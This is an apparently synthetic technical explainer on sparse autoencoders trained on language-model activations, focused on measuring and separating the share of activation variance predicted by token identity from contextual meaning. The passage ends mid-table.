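# Separating meaning from token identity in sparse dictionaries of language-model activations

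## What is a sparse dictionary, and why does it matter which token is present?

A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that a small neural network learns from the internal states of a language model. A handful of these directions, added together in the right amounts, approximately rebuild any one state. Researchers build these dictionaries because the raw states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, and they hope that each direction stands for something a person could name, such as a famous bridge or an error in code. Many of the learned directions turn out to indicate that a particular word, or piece of a word, is present, which anyone could see by looking at the text. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to subtract what the word alone predicts before looking for features, and consider what else that would remove.

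### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The three models studied in *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) have vocabularies ranging from 50,257 entries in GPT-2 to 256,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Token identity means which vocabulary entry is at a given position, regardless of the surrounding text.

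The model first looks up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains, each layer has a self-attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector further. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The value of the residual stream at one layer, for one token position, is an activation. In models that predict the next token, attention doesn't use later tokens, so an activation depends only on the token at its position and the ones before it.

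Each layer adds to a sum that starts with the token's embedding, so the embedding remains a term in that sum at every layer, although later layers may cancel part of it. Token identity therefore contributes directly to the activation rather than merely correlating with it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for units of study other than individual neurons because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in their small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the features are directions in the space of activations, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of trying to recover them.

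Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of that year. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is far larger than the length of $\mathbf{x}$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ plus a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

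$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises nonzero values, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. Without the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values.

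A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its value $f_i$ and its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

That loss has no term for meaning. Giving a pattern its own latent lowers the loss if the pattern recurs often enough and makes up a large enough part of the activation, whether it represents a topic or a comma.

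Templeton and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the dictionary's units "features". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "latent" for the learned direction and "feature" for the concept the model actually operates on, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) makes much the same distinction. Using two terms is better because a latent is part of a trained dictionary, while any claim about which feature it represents is a hypothesis that can be wrong.

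The hypothesis is usually a verbal label. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, collected passages on which a latent was active, had a language model describe what the passages had in common, and then had it use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. One latent from an early layer scored 0.55 as a detector of the letter W and words beginning with it, while another scored 0.19 for legal terms and court cases. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses a method that takes less compute because it needs no language model to write the label. It labels each latent with the five distinct tokens on which the latent reached its highest values,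 which almost inevitably makes latents look like token detectors.

Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by suggesting a concept where there is none. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined a latent in a public GPT-2 dictionary whose automatic label described intensifying adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale. The latent fired on 47.5 per cent of all their inputs, with little difference between the senses of 232 ambiguous words such as *foot*, *church* and *cell*. They conclude that it encodes word form. But a latent that fires on nearly half of all inputs cannot distinguish words very well either, so perhaps the safer conclusion is only that the label is wrong.

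### "The" and plant biology

Cunningham and colleagues found latents that fire only on the token "the". If such a latent fires on every "the", a list of the tokens in a text is enough to predict its activity. But a latent can fire only on one token without firing every time that token occurs. The same dictionary had several latents that fired only on apostrophes, and which one fired depended on the word before the apostrophe. One fired in "I'll" and "they'll", and another in "don't" and "won't".

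A latent can instead represent the subject of a passage. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses a sentence about photosynthesis to illustrate a latent that would represent discussion of plant biology. It would stay active through the whole sentence, on "is", "the" and "by" as much as on "plants". Knowing that the current token is "the" barely helps predict whether this latent is active, since "the" is just as common in tax law. Knowing that the token is "photosynthesis" strongly suggests that it is. Topic latents are therefore partly predictable from tokens too, and differ from token latents in degree rather than in kind.

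That plant-biology latent is hypothetical, but Bhalla and colleagues obtained latents that behave this way by adding a term to the SAE loss that encourages activations to stay steady from one token to the next. They spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active latents changed where one text met the next and stayed fairly steady within each text.

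Most tokens activate a mixture of latents. Grindrod looked up the word "growing", from a sentence in *Moby-Dick*, in the public dictionary that Bricken and colleagues had made from a one-layer model. Four latents were noticeably active: one for "grow" and its forms, one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one for verbs related to the body. Token identity alone can explain the "grow" and "-ing" latents, and the "grow" latent was by far the strongest. Grindrod hand-picked this example because so few latents were active.

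Both kinds of latent can have high interpretability scores, so the score does not distinguish them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives examples of long-lasting latents, which follow a subject, and short-lived ones, which respond to local strings and templates. All of these examples score above 0.85.

The difference matters in practice to people who use SAEs. Bricken and colleagues hoped to monitor a network for the activity of a chosen feature, and to change its behaviour by altering the feature's value. A latent that fires on the word "lie" would be little help in monitoring for deception, because it would fire on a dictionary entry and stay at zero during a lie that doesn't use the word. To change behaviour, one can steer the model by adding a latent's direction to the activations while it writes, but Bhalla and colleagues report that strong steering with standard SAEs often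 makes the model repeat tokens. They also audited a set of answer pairs in which people had marked the answer they preferred. Their steadier latents picked out crime and violence in the rejected answers and led them to notice that these answers were also longer, while a standard SAE picked out bicycle components.

### What "bank" means before and after context

So far "meaning" has covered two things that come apart as soon as a word is ambiguous. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) works through "bank", which can be a financial institution, the edge of a river or a long seat. Every occurrence starts from the same vector. On one theoretical model, that vector is roughly an average of hypothetical vectors for the separate senses, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

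$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bank}} \approx p_{\text{finance}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{finance}} + p_{\text{river}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{river}} + p_{\text{seat}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{seat}}$$

Lexical meaning is what a word means regardless of context. For example, "bank" has to do with money, or possibly with rivers. Contextual meaning is what the surrounding text adds, including which sense of the word is meant and the topic of the passage. Shallow statistics are simple facts about the text that don't involve meaning, such as that the token is "bank", how common it is, or that "the" comes before it.

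Liu and Han followed four occurrences of "bank" through the layers of GPT-2. They used independent component analysis, an older method that finds directions whose values depart furthest from a bell curve, so their units are components, not SAE latents. At the embedding, all four occurrences are identical, and their strongest components include one for banks and mortgages and one for the letter B. By layer 10, the "grassy bank" where a woman sits brings up components for crouching, body movement and open areas, while the bank where she queued earlier brings up investment. The last "bank" is later described as made of earth and holding back a river, but its components still concern finance. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the activations at that position depend only on the text so far, which has mentioned only counters, accounts and vaults.

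Lexical meaning depends only on which token is present. A procedure that removes everything the token predicts will therefore remove the banks-and-mortgages component along with the letter B. Whether that is desirable depends on what one wants from a "semantic" feature, and the literature uses the word in two senses. Distributional semantics, the tradition in which Grindrod places word embeddings, studies the meanings of individual words and represents each word with one vector. Bhalla and colleagues use "semantic" only for what does not depend on the specific token.

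Evidence is mixed on whether SAE latents separate the senses of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports words, including "space" and "ball", for which the most active latent changes with the sense. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent from an ordinary SAE on Gemma 2 9B that mixes baked cookies with browser cookies. Ait Hou and Hwa studied word form and meaning more systematically, though in neurons rather than SAE latents. They compared sentence pairs that share a word but not its sense with pairs that share a sense but not the word. In all nine models, activity was more similar when the pair shared a word than when it shared a sense. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared sense.

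### The same problem in brain imaging

Neuroscientists who study how the brain responds to films or speech have to separate simple properties of the stimulus from its meaning too. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a blood-oxygen signal in small volumes of brain tissue, the voxels. Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* sets out how to build an encoding model from such recordings. The researcher describes the stimulus at each moment by a group of numbers, a feature space, which might hold the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the categories of the objects on view. A regression then predicts the response $y_v$ of each voxel $v$ at time $t$ from the stimulus properties $s_j$:

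$$y_v(t) = \sum_j \beta_{vj}\, s_j(t) + \varepsilon_v(t)$$

Ridge regression keeps the weights $\beta_{vj}$ small to limit overfitting, and delayed copies of each property allow for the lag in blood flow. Researchers then test how well the fitted model predicts responses to stimuli not used in fitting. They can measure this by the share of variance the model explains, $1 - \mathrm{Var}(y_v - \hat{y}_v)/\mathrm{Var}(y_v)$. If the model predicts these responses significantly better than chance, the voxel carries some of the information in the feature space. When several feature spaces predict the same voxel, researchers fit them jointly and divide the explained variance among them.

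The method carries over almost directly to language models. In brain research, the properties of the stimulus are used to predict a voxel's response. In a language model, the activation or the value of a single latent takes the voxel's place, and token identity is the simplest feature space to try. The token share is the fraction of variance that token identity predicts. It is close to one for a latent that fires on every "the", and much lower for one that responds to text about plant biology. (In brain research a "feature" is a predictor, whereas in SAE work it is what the latent stands for.) Language models are easier to work with in one respect, because their activations are repeatable. A brain does not respond identically to the same film twice, so Gallant Lab first estimates how much of a voxel's variance repeats. A language model that processes the same text twice produces the same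 activations, apart from rounding, so any variance the token doesn't explain must come from the preceding text and the token's position in it.

### Remove it, model it or report it

Features can be defined on the whole activation or only on what remains after removing the part the token accounts for. One way to do the second is to train the dictionary on $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}_t$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the average activation on token $t$. Ait Hou and Hwa tried a narrower kind of removal, on neuron activations and without training a new dictionary. For 62 words, they took the difference between the word's average activation and that of its synonyms, found the main directions of those differences, and deleted them. Deleting 20 directions, at most 1 per cent of the space, reduced the advantage of shared word form over shared meaning by 37 to 51 per cent.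 Deleting 50 reversed it. It is not obvious how many directions within that range should be deleted.

Modelling the token part jointly avoids having to decide in advance how much to take out. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give the decoder a learned vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{u}_t + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

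The encoder still receives the full activation. But $\mathbf{u}_t$ already supplies a baseline for the token without making the code less sparse, so a latent that only reconstructs the token no longer lowers the loss much. They proposed this after estimating that 35 to 45 per cent of the latents in one public GPT-2 dictionary mainly reconstructed common single tokens.

The remaining option is to keep the token part and report it. Liu and Han do something close to this by having annotators tag each component by scope, from "word" through "phrase" and "sentence" to "global". Of 150 components sampled from three models, 54 were tagged "word". Nobody has to decide beforehand that lexical meaning is a nuisance, and users who want only contextual components can filter the list. With an SAE, though, the tags come after training, when the dictionary has already used many of its latents on tokens.

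## How much of an activation can be predicted from the token alone?

Subtracting each token's average activation would remove most of what an SAE has to reconstruct if those averages differed widely, but almost nothing if they were nearly the same. The token share measures where a given layer of a given model lies between these extremes. Its definition uses only means and squares, but its value depends heavily on the estimation method and the text positions included.

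### The token mean and the remainder

Take a position at random from a large body of text. Let $t$ be its token, $\mathbf{x}$ its activation at some layer, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average activation over all positions. The average over only the positions that hold token $t$ is the token mean, $\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid t]$. Any activation is its token mean plus a remainder:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{m}_t + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}_t$$

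The variance of the activations is their average squared distance from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Putting the split into that distance and multiplying out gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{m}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{r}\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{m}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu})\cdot \mathbf{r}\big]$$

For any one token, $\mathbf{m}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is a fixed vector and $\mathbf{r}$ averages to zero, so the last term vanishes. What is left is the law of total variance: the total equals the variance between tokens plus the variance within them. The token share is the between-token part as a fraction of the total:

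$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{m}_t-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{r}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2}$$

A regression gives the same split. Its inputs are one indicator per vocabulary entry, equal to 1 where that entry is present and 0 elsewhere. Exactly one indicator equals 1 at each position, so the regression predicts a single vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ for each token. Least squares chooses each $\mathbf{u}_t$ separately to minimize the average squared distance to that token's activations. The mean $\mathbf{m}_t$ minimizes this distance, so $\mathbf{u}_t = \mathbf{m}_t$ and the variance the regression explains is $S$. No other function of the token can explain more. The token share is therefore the score of an encoding model whose only feature space is token identity.

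The formulas also hold for a single latent, with the number $f_i$ in place of the vector. Suppose a latent equals 1 on a fraction $q$ of one token's occurrences and 0 everywhere else. If that token makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, the latent's token share is $q(1-p)/(1-pq)$, which is close to $q$ for a rare token. An apostrophe latent that fires on a quarter of all apostrophes therefore has a token share of about 25 per cent.

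### An example with four values

Suppose a text uses only two tokens, A and B. Each can appear in two contexts, and all four combinations are equally common. The activation is a single number that depends on both the token and the context.

| Token | Context | Activation | Token mean | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| A | second | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| B | first | 0 | 1 | −1 |
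| B | second | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The overall mean is 3. Both token means lie 2 away from it, so the between-token variance is 4. Every activation lies 1 away from its token mean, so the within-token variance is 1. The token share is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent.

But the remainder is −1 in the first context and +1 in the second, whichever token is present, so it determines the context exactly. The token and the context are each one yes-or-no fact, but the token moves the activation further. A high token share is therefore not evidence that a model represents context poorly. The share still matters for training an SAE, because the SAE's loss measures squared distance. In this example, getting the token right removes four times as much error as getting the context right.

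The remainder can also contain information about the token. If B took the values −2 and 4, its mean would still be 1, but its remainders would be −3 and +3, and their size would identify the token as B. Subtracting token means guarantees only that the remainder averages zero for every token.

### Estimating the means from real text

Estimating the token means from a finite sample inflates the share of variance that the token appears to predict. If a token occurs once, its mean is its only activation, so its remainder is zero and the token appears to predict the activation perfectly. In general, the noise in a mean over $n$ occurrences adds $1/n$ of the within-token variance to the apparent between-token part. Shuffling the activations at random among $N$ positions holding $V$ different tokens would make the true share zero, but the calculated share would still average $(V-1)/(N-1)$. In a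 million positions, that is 5 per cent for 50,000 different tokens and 20 per cent for 200,000, which is possible with a vocabulary as large as Gemma 2's.

The usual remedy is to estimate the means on one set of documents and measure the squared error on another. Splitting by document is safer than splitting by position, because a word that recurs within a document usually recurs with the same topic, and the topic would leak into the test. Held-out estimates instead understate how much the token predicts. For a token that occurs $n$ times in the first set, the expected squared error is $1+1/n$ times the within-token variance, so a mean based on one occurrence has twice the error of the true mean. Ridge regression reduces this problem by multiplying the distance between each token's mean and the overall mean by $n/(n+\lambda)$. The means of common tokens barely change, those of rare tokens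 change a lot, and unseen tokens get the overall mean.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) instead keeps only tokens that occur at least 50 times, which limits the noise to 2 per cent of the within-token variance. This cut-off could bias the result towards common words, but the shares hardly changed when a larger sample raised the number of qualifying tokens from about 500 to about 25,000.

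*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a neater correction. It divides the occurrences into two halves, estimates each mean separately in each half, and takes the dot product of the two estimates instead of the squared length of one. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it cancels on average, leaving the squared length of the true vector. In a test on an artificial representation with planted components of known size, the method recovered them almost exactly.

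The same difficulties are worse for token pairs and longer sequences. Grouping positions by their last two tokens divides each token's occurrences more finely, so the true share can only rise, and grouping by the whole text so far brings it to 100 per cent. How fast it rises in between is hard to measure, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs and most never occur in any sample one could process. Dooms and Wilhelm avoided averaging by running GPT-2 on only the last few tokens, and found that three tokens generally gave an adequate approximation to the full-context activation at every layer.

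They judged the approximation by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In GPT-2, this measure makes any approximation look better than it is. Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that even randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, and almost 1 in the last layer.

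### What happens from layer to layer

The token share is exactly 100 per cent at the embedding of a model such as Llama 2, which adds no position vector there. For later layers, researchers have mostly measured related quantities that are easy to confuse with the token share.

The best-known estimate is from Ethayarajh, who reported that a static embedding (one fixed vector per word) can explain less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's activations in all layers of GPT-2 and two other early models, BERT and ELMo. Ethayarajh took the activations of one word in many sentences, found the single direction that captured the most variance, and subtracted the proportion that such a direction captures for randomly chosen words. For GPT-2, the proportion before subtraction was around 30 per cent in layers 2 to 11. The procedure treats each word separately, so it leaves out the differences between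 words, which make up the whole numerator of the token share, and the result does not show that the token share is below 5 per cent.

Ethayarajh compared representations of the same word in different contexts and found that their similarity, corrected for the general similarity of all words, fell with depth in all three models. Words like "the", "of" and "to" varied most across contexts, although they hardly have separate senses. Ambiguous words are therefore not the main source of within-token variance.

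*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) separates the activations of GPT-2 Medium into the token's embedding and everything the layers have added to it. The embedding has a length of about 3.1 throughout. The added part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23 and points partly against the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35. At that angle, an added part of length 8.9 leaves the activation with no component along the embedding. The measurement cannot establish the paper's suggestion that context is overwriting token identity, because the added part includes whatever the layers compute from the token itself, such as the word's meaning, and that belongs to the token mean. A layer could cancel the embedding, write the same identity in another direction, and leave the token share unchanged.

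A token can sometimes be recovered from an activation even when another token contributed more to it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that some other token contributed more to an activation than its own token did at 30 per cent of positions in the last two layers, but attempts to recover the token's identity failed less often than that at every layer. Whether tokens remain distinguishable also depends on the training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that occurrences of "is", "are", "was" and "were" become mixed together in models trained to predict the next word, whereas models trained to fill in hidden words separate them again.

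In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activations of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, but not at other tokens, the probes' accuracy on that token and the ones before it dropped sharply within the early layers. This is probably because the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has much to do with compass directions.

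When a probe fails, the information may still be in the activation in a form the probe wasn't trained to read. Still, the result suggests that the share of an activation the token predicts varies widely between positions in the same layer, so a single average for the layer is misleading. At "astern", the last token should predict little of the activation, and the last four tokens should predict much more.

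Abrahao applied the law of total variance to 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but grouped the activations by the *next* token, at a layer close to the output. The next token accounted for 9 to 21 per cent of the variance in 13 of the models and 31 per cent in GPT-2 XL, with no consistent trend by size. These figures are not the token share, because the next token is not part of the input at that position, but they show that the calculation works on a vocabulary of realistic size and gives stable results.

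*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) groups activations by the current token and by the task that the model must infer from its context. In three experiments, token and task together accounted for most of the variance once the context was long. This total does not separate the token's share from the task's.

### Position and topic

The remainder contains everything that varies while the token stays the same, and some of that has little to do with meaning. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position $p$ of text $c$ without using tokens at all:

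$$\mathbf{x}_{c,p} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{pos}_p + \mathbf{ctx}_c + \mathbf{resid}_{c,p}$$

Here $\mathbf{pos}_p$ is the average activation at position $p$ over all texts, minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and $\mathbf{ctx}_c$ is the average activation in text $c$ over all positions, minus $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. This decomposition has the form of a two-way analysis of variance. Every text contributes one activation at every position, so the variances of the three varying parts add up exactly to the total variance.

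The position vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, that takes up only about a dozen dimensions. The context vectors cluster by document and topic, and are nearly orthogonal to the position vectors. The position part's strength varies greatly between models. Song and Zhong measured the ratio of the strength of its strongest direction to that of the strongest direction in the activations as a whole. On web text, the ratio was 0.98 in layer 6 of GPT-2 and 0.08 in its last layer. In Llama 2, which handles position inside its attention layers, the ratio stayed near 0.15.

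This equation has no separate term for token identity. Most of its effect is in $\mathbf{resid}$, where the two researchers found token-specific information, but a token that is common in texts on one topic also contributes to $\mathbf{ctx}$. Adding a token term would not split the variance as cleanly, because tokens do not occur equally often in every text, and part of the variance would be shared between token and topic.

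An additive split also assumes that context shifts every token in the same way. Houghton and colleagues tested this with words that can belong to more than one grammatical class, such as "walk". They separated the part that all uses of "walk" share, the part that all verbs share, and the part specific to "walk" as a verb. This last part was present in all six pretrained models and grew from layer to layer. Subtracting a token mean therefore leaves context effects that are specific to the token.

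### Why the denominator matters

All of these fractions have total variance as their denominator, and in many models a handful of positions supply nearly all of that variance. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times as long as any other token's. These include the first token of every text. Researchers call these massive activations and connect them with attention sinks, positions that attract attention almost regardless of what they contain. If 1 position in 100 lies 50 times as far from the mean as the rest, it supplies about 96 per cent of the variance.

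In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect in the middle layers of several models. They calculated the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most, with and without the first position of each text.

| Model | PC1's share, all positions | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
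| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping one position per text solves the problem in GPT-2 but barely helps in Qwen, where other positions also have massive activations. PC1's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5 per cent at the embedding, 93 per cent at layer 3 and 45 per cent at layer 10. Song and Zhong's ratio of 0.98 shows that position dominates one direction, but they had removed the first token. Judging by the GPT-2 figures, that direction probably holds only a few per cent of the remaining variance.

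The token share inherits the problem. Variance adds up over directions at right angles to each other, so if PC1 holds a fraction $w_1$ of it,

$$S = w_1 S_1 + (1-w_1)\, S_{\text{rest}}$$

where $S_1$ is the token share along PC1 and $S_{\text{rest}}$ the token share of everything else. Suppose $w_1$ is 97 per cent and $S_{\text{rest}}$ is 50 per cent. By default Llama's tokenizer puts the same start marker at the beginning of every text. That marker always has the same activation, so the token predicts it perfectly, $S_1$ is close to 1, and the overall token share comes out at about 98 per cent. In GPT-2 an ordinary word comes first. The same word mostly occurs later in texts, with an ordinary activation, so it is a poor guide to the massive one. $S_1$ is then close to 0 and the overall share is under 2 per cent. Two models with identical token shares everywhere else would seem to be opposites.

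Information about the token may lie almost entirely outside the dominant direction (PC1). Delisle and Tan used the middle-layer activations of eight models to predict how common the current token was in their training sample. In every model, the full activation explained over 91 per cent of the variation in log frequency, while PC1 alone never explained more than 1.4 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 0.1 per cent of variance outside PC1 was enough to predict token frequency as well as the full activation. This reverses the roles that large and small variance had in the four-value example.

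Some studies distort the result further by dividing by the average squared length of the activations instead of their variance, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* does for SAE reconstruction. The overall mean then counts as explained. In the four-value example, the average squared activation is 14, so the token would appear to account for 13/14 of the total, or 93 per cent, instead of 80 per cent.

Anyone reporting a token share therefore has to say which positions it covers. One can drop the first position and any special markers, or filter activations by length. On Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded activations more than five times as long as the median, which removed 0.8 per cent of positions and lowered PC1's share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. One can also report the token share with PC1 removed, or rescale every dimension to the same variance, though rescaling measures something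 different because it gives weak dimensions as much weight as strong ones.

The same inflated total affects SAEs. Those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1. In GPT-2, of the 50 latents whose removal most worsened the model's predictions, 47 did not reappear when they retrained the SAE from a different random start. The loss they used limits only the number of active latents, so many different combinations can rebuild PC1 equally well, and each training run found a different one.

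To fix this, they subtracted PC1 before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the proportion of top latents that reappeared rose from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The error outside PC1 fell in every model, by as much as a third in Qwen. Adding PC1 back matters because Qwen needs it, even though it carries almost no information about the current token. When they fixed Qwen's PC1 value at its average while the model ran, prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

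## How many learned latents only track tokens, and why?

How well token identity predicts activations doesn't determine how many latents track particular tokens. Even if token identity predicted much of every activation, a dictionary could rebuild that part from latents that each respond to thousands of words. For one GPT-2 dictionary, estimates of the number of token-tracking latents range from one to over a third of all latents, depending on the definition.

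### Running each token alone

The high estimate comes from Dooms and Wilhelm. They studied RES-JB, a public set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model separately, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and recorded which latents became active. The marker kept the token out of the first position, where GPT-2 produces its massive activations.

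At layer 8, 76 per cent of the latents activated on at least one token presented alone. These latents might not track the same token in ordinary text, so Dooms and Wilhelm also checked what activated them in longer passages. For 39 per cent of these latents, the token that activated them most when alone was also the one they responded to in context, and for 66 per cent, at least one of the lone tokens matched. These shares equal about 30 and 50 per cent of the whole dictionary. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. That range lies between the two figures, but they do not state the exact rule behind it.

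They also estimated that almost 70 per cent of latents reconstruct common pairs of tokens. The two groups must overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100 per cent. A latent that fires on "told" alone, for example, will usually also fire on "was told". A minority of the layer-8 latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed more related to meaning.

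Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 latents of the layer-8 dictionary by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "With", and four responded to a set of tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm count these latents as uninteresting, but one of the sets is "solved", "addressed" and "resolved", which share little except their meaning. That latent represents lexical meaning even though a list of tokens predicts it.

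The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. Across two studies, latents became narrower as the dictionary grew, from many tokens to one token, and then to one token in a particular context. Dooms and Wilhelm found that small dictionaries for layer 8 were too small to include latents that respond to only a few tokens. Medium-sized ones had latents for sets of tokens, and large ones had latents for specific tokens. In the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues, even the smallest dictionaries contained latents that fired on every occurrence of one token, such as the "P" in "Pattern". In larger dictionaries, these split into latents for "P" in different contexts. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the". The lone-token test would probably miss a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, because it presents "the" without the surrounding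 mathematics.

Token latents are useful for reconstruction if a token's activation in running text stays close to the activation it produces alone. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this on about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens, comparing the activation at the last position with the activation of every lone token at the same layer. The cosine similarities were high, but in GPT-2 they are high for almost any pair of activations. Ranking the lone tokens by similarity largely avoids this problem, because a direction that all activations share raises every token's similarity. In every layer of every model they tried, including Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the closest lone token was the one at that position, or a variant differing only in capitals or spaces, for more than 20 per cent of prompts. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2, the exact token came closest for 35 to 77 per cent of prompts.

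Context can have a large effect on the model's next-word prediction even when it changes the activation only slightly. Dooms and Wilhelm point out that replacing an activation with one computed from only the last few tokens makes the model's predictions worse. The SAE loss measures distance, so it gives little weight to these small changes in the activation, whatever their effect on the prediction.

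### Latents for a single word

The lowest counts come from a much stricter definition. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* searched 3.5 million latents in five models for ones that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be an extended version of the study, adds a sixth model and brings the total to 3.9 million latents.

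For each latent, they took the 20 tokens on which it was most active. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are its two highest values, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Purity is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent word fills, counting variants such as "Follow" and "follows" as the same word. The main count requires a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a whole word rather than a word piece. The number of GPT-2 latents that qualify depends heavily on these choices.

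| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole words only | Latents | Share of all 294,912 |
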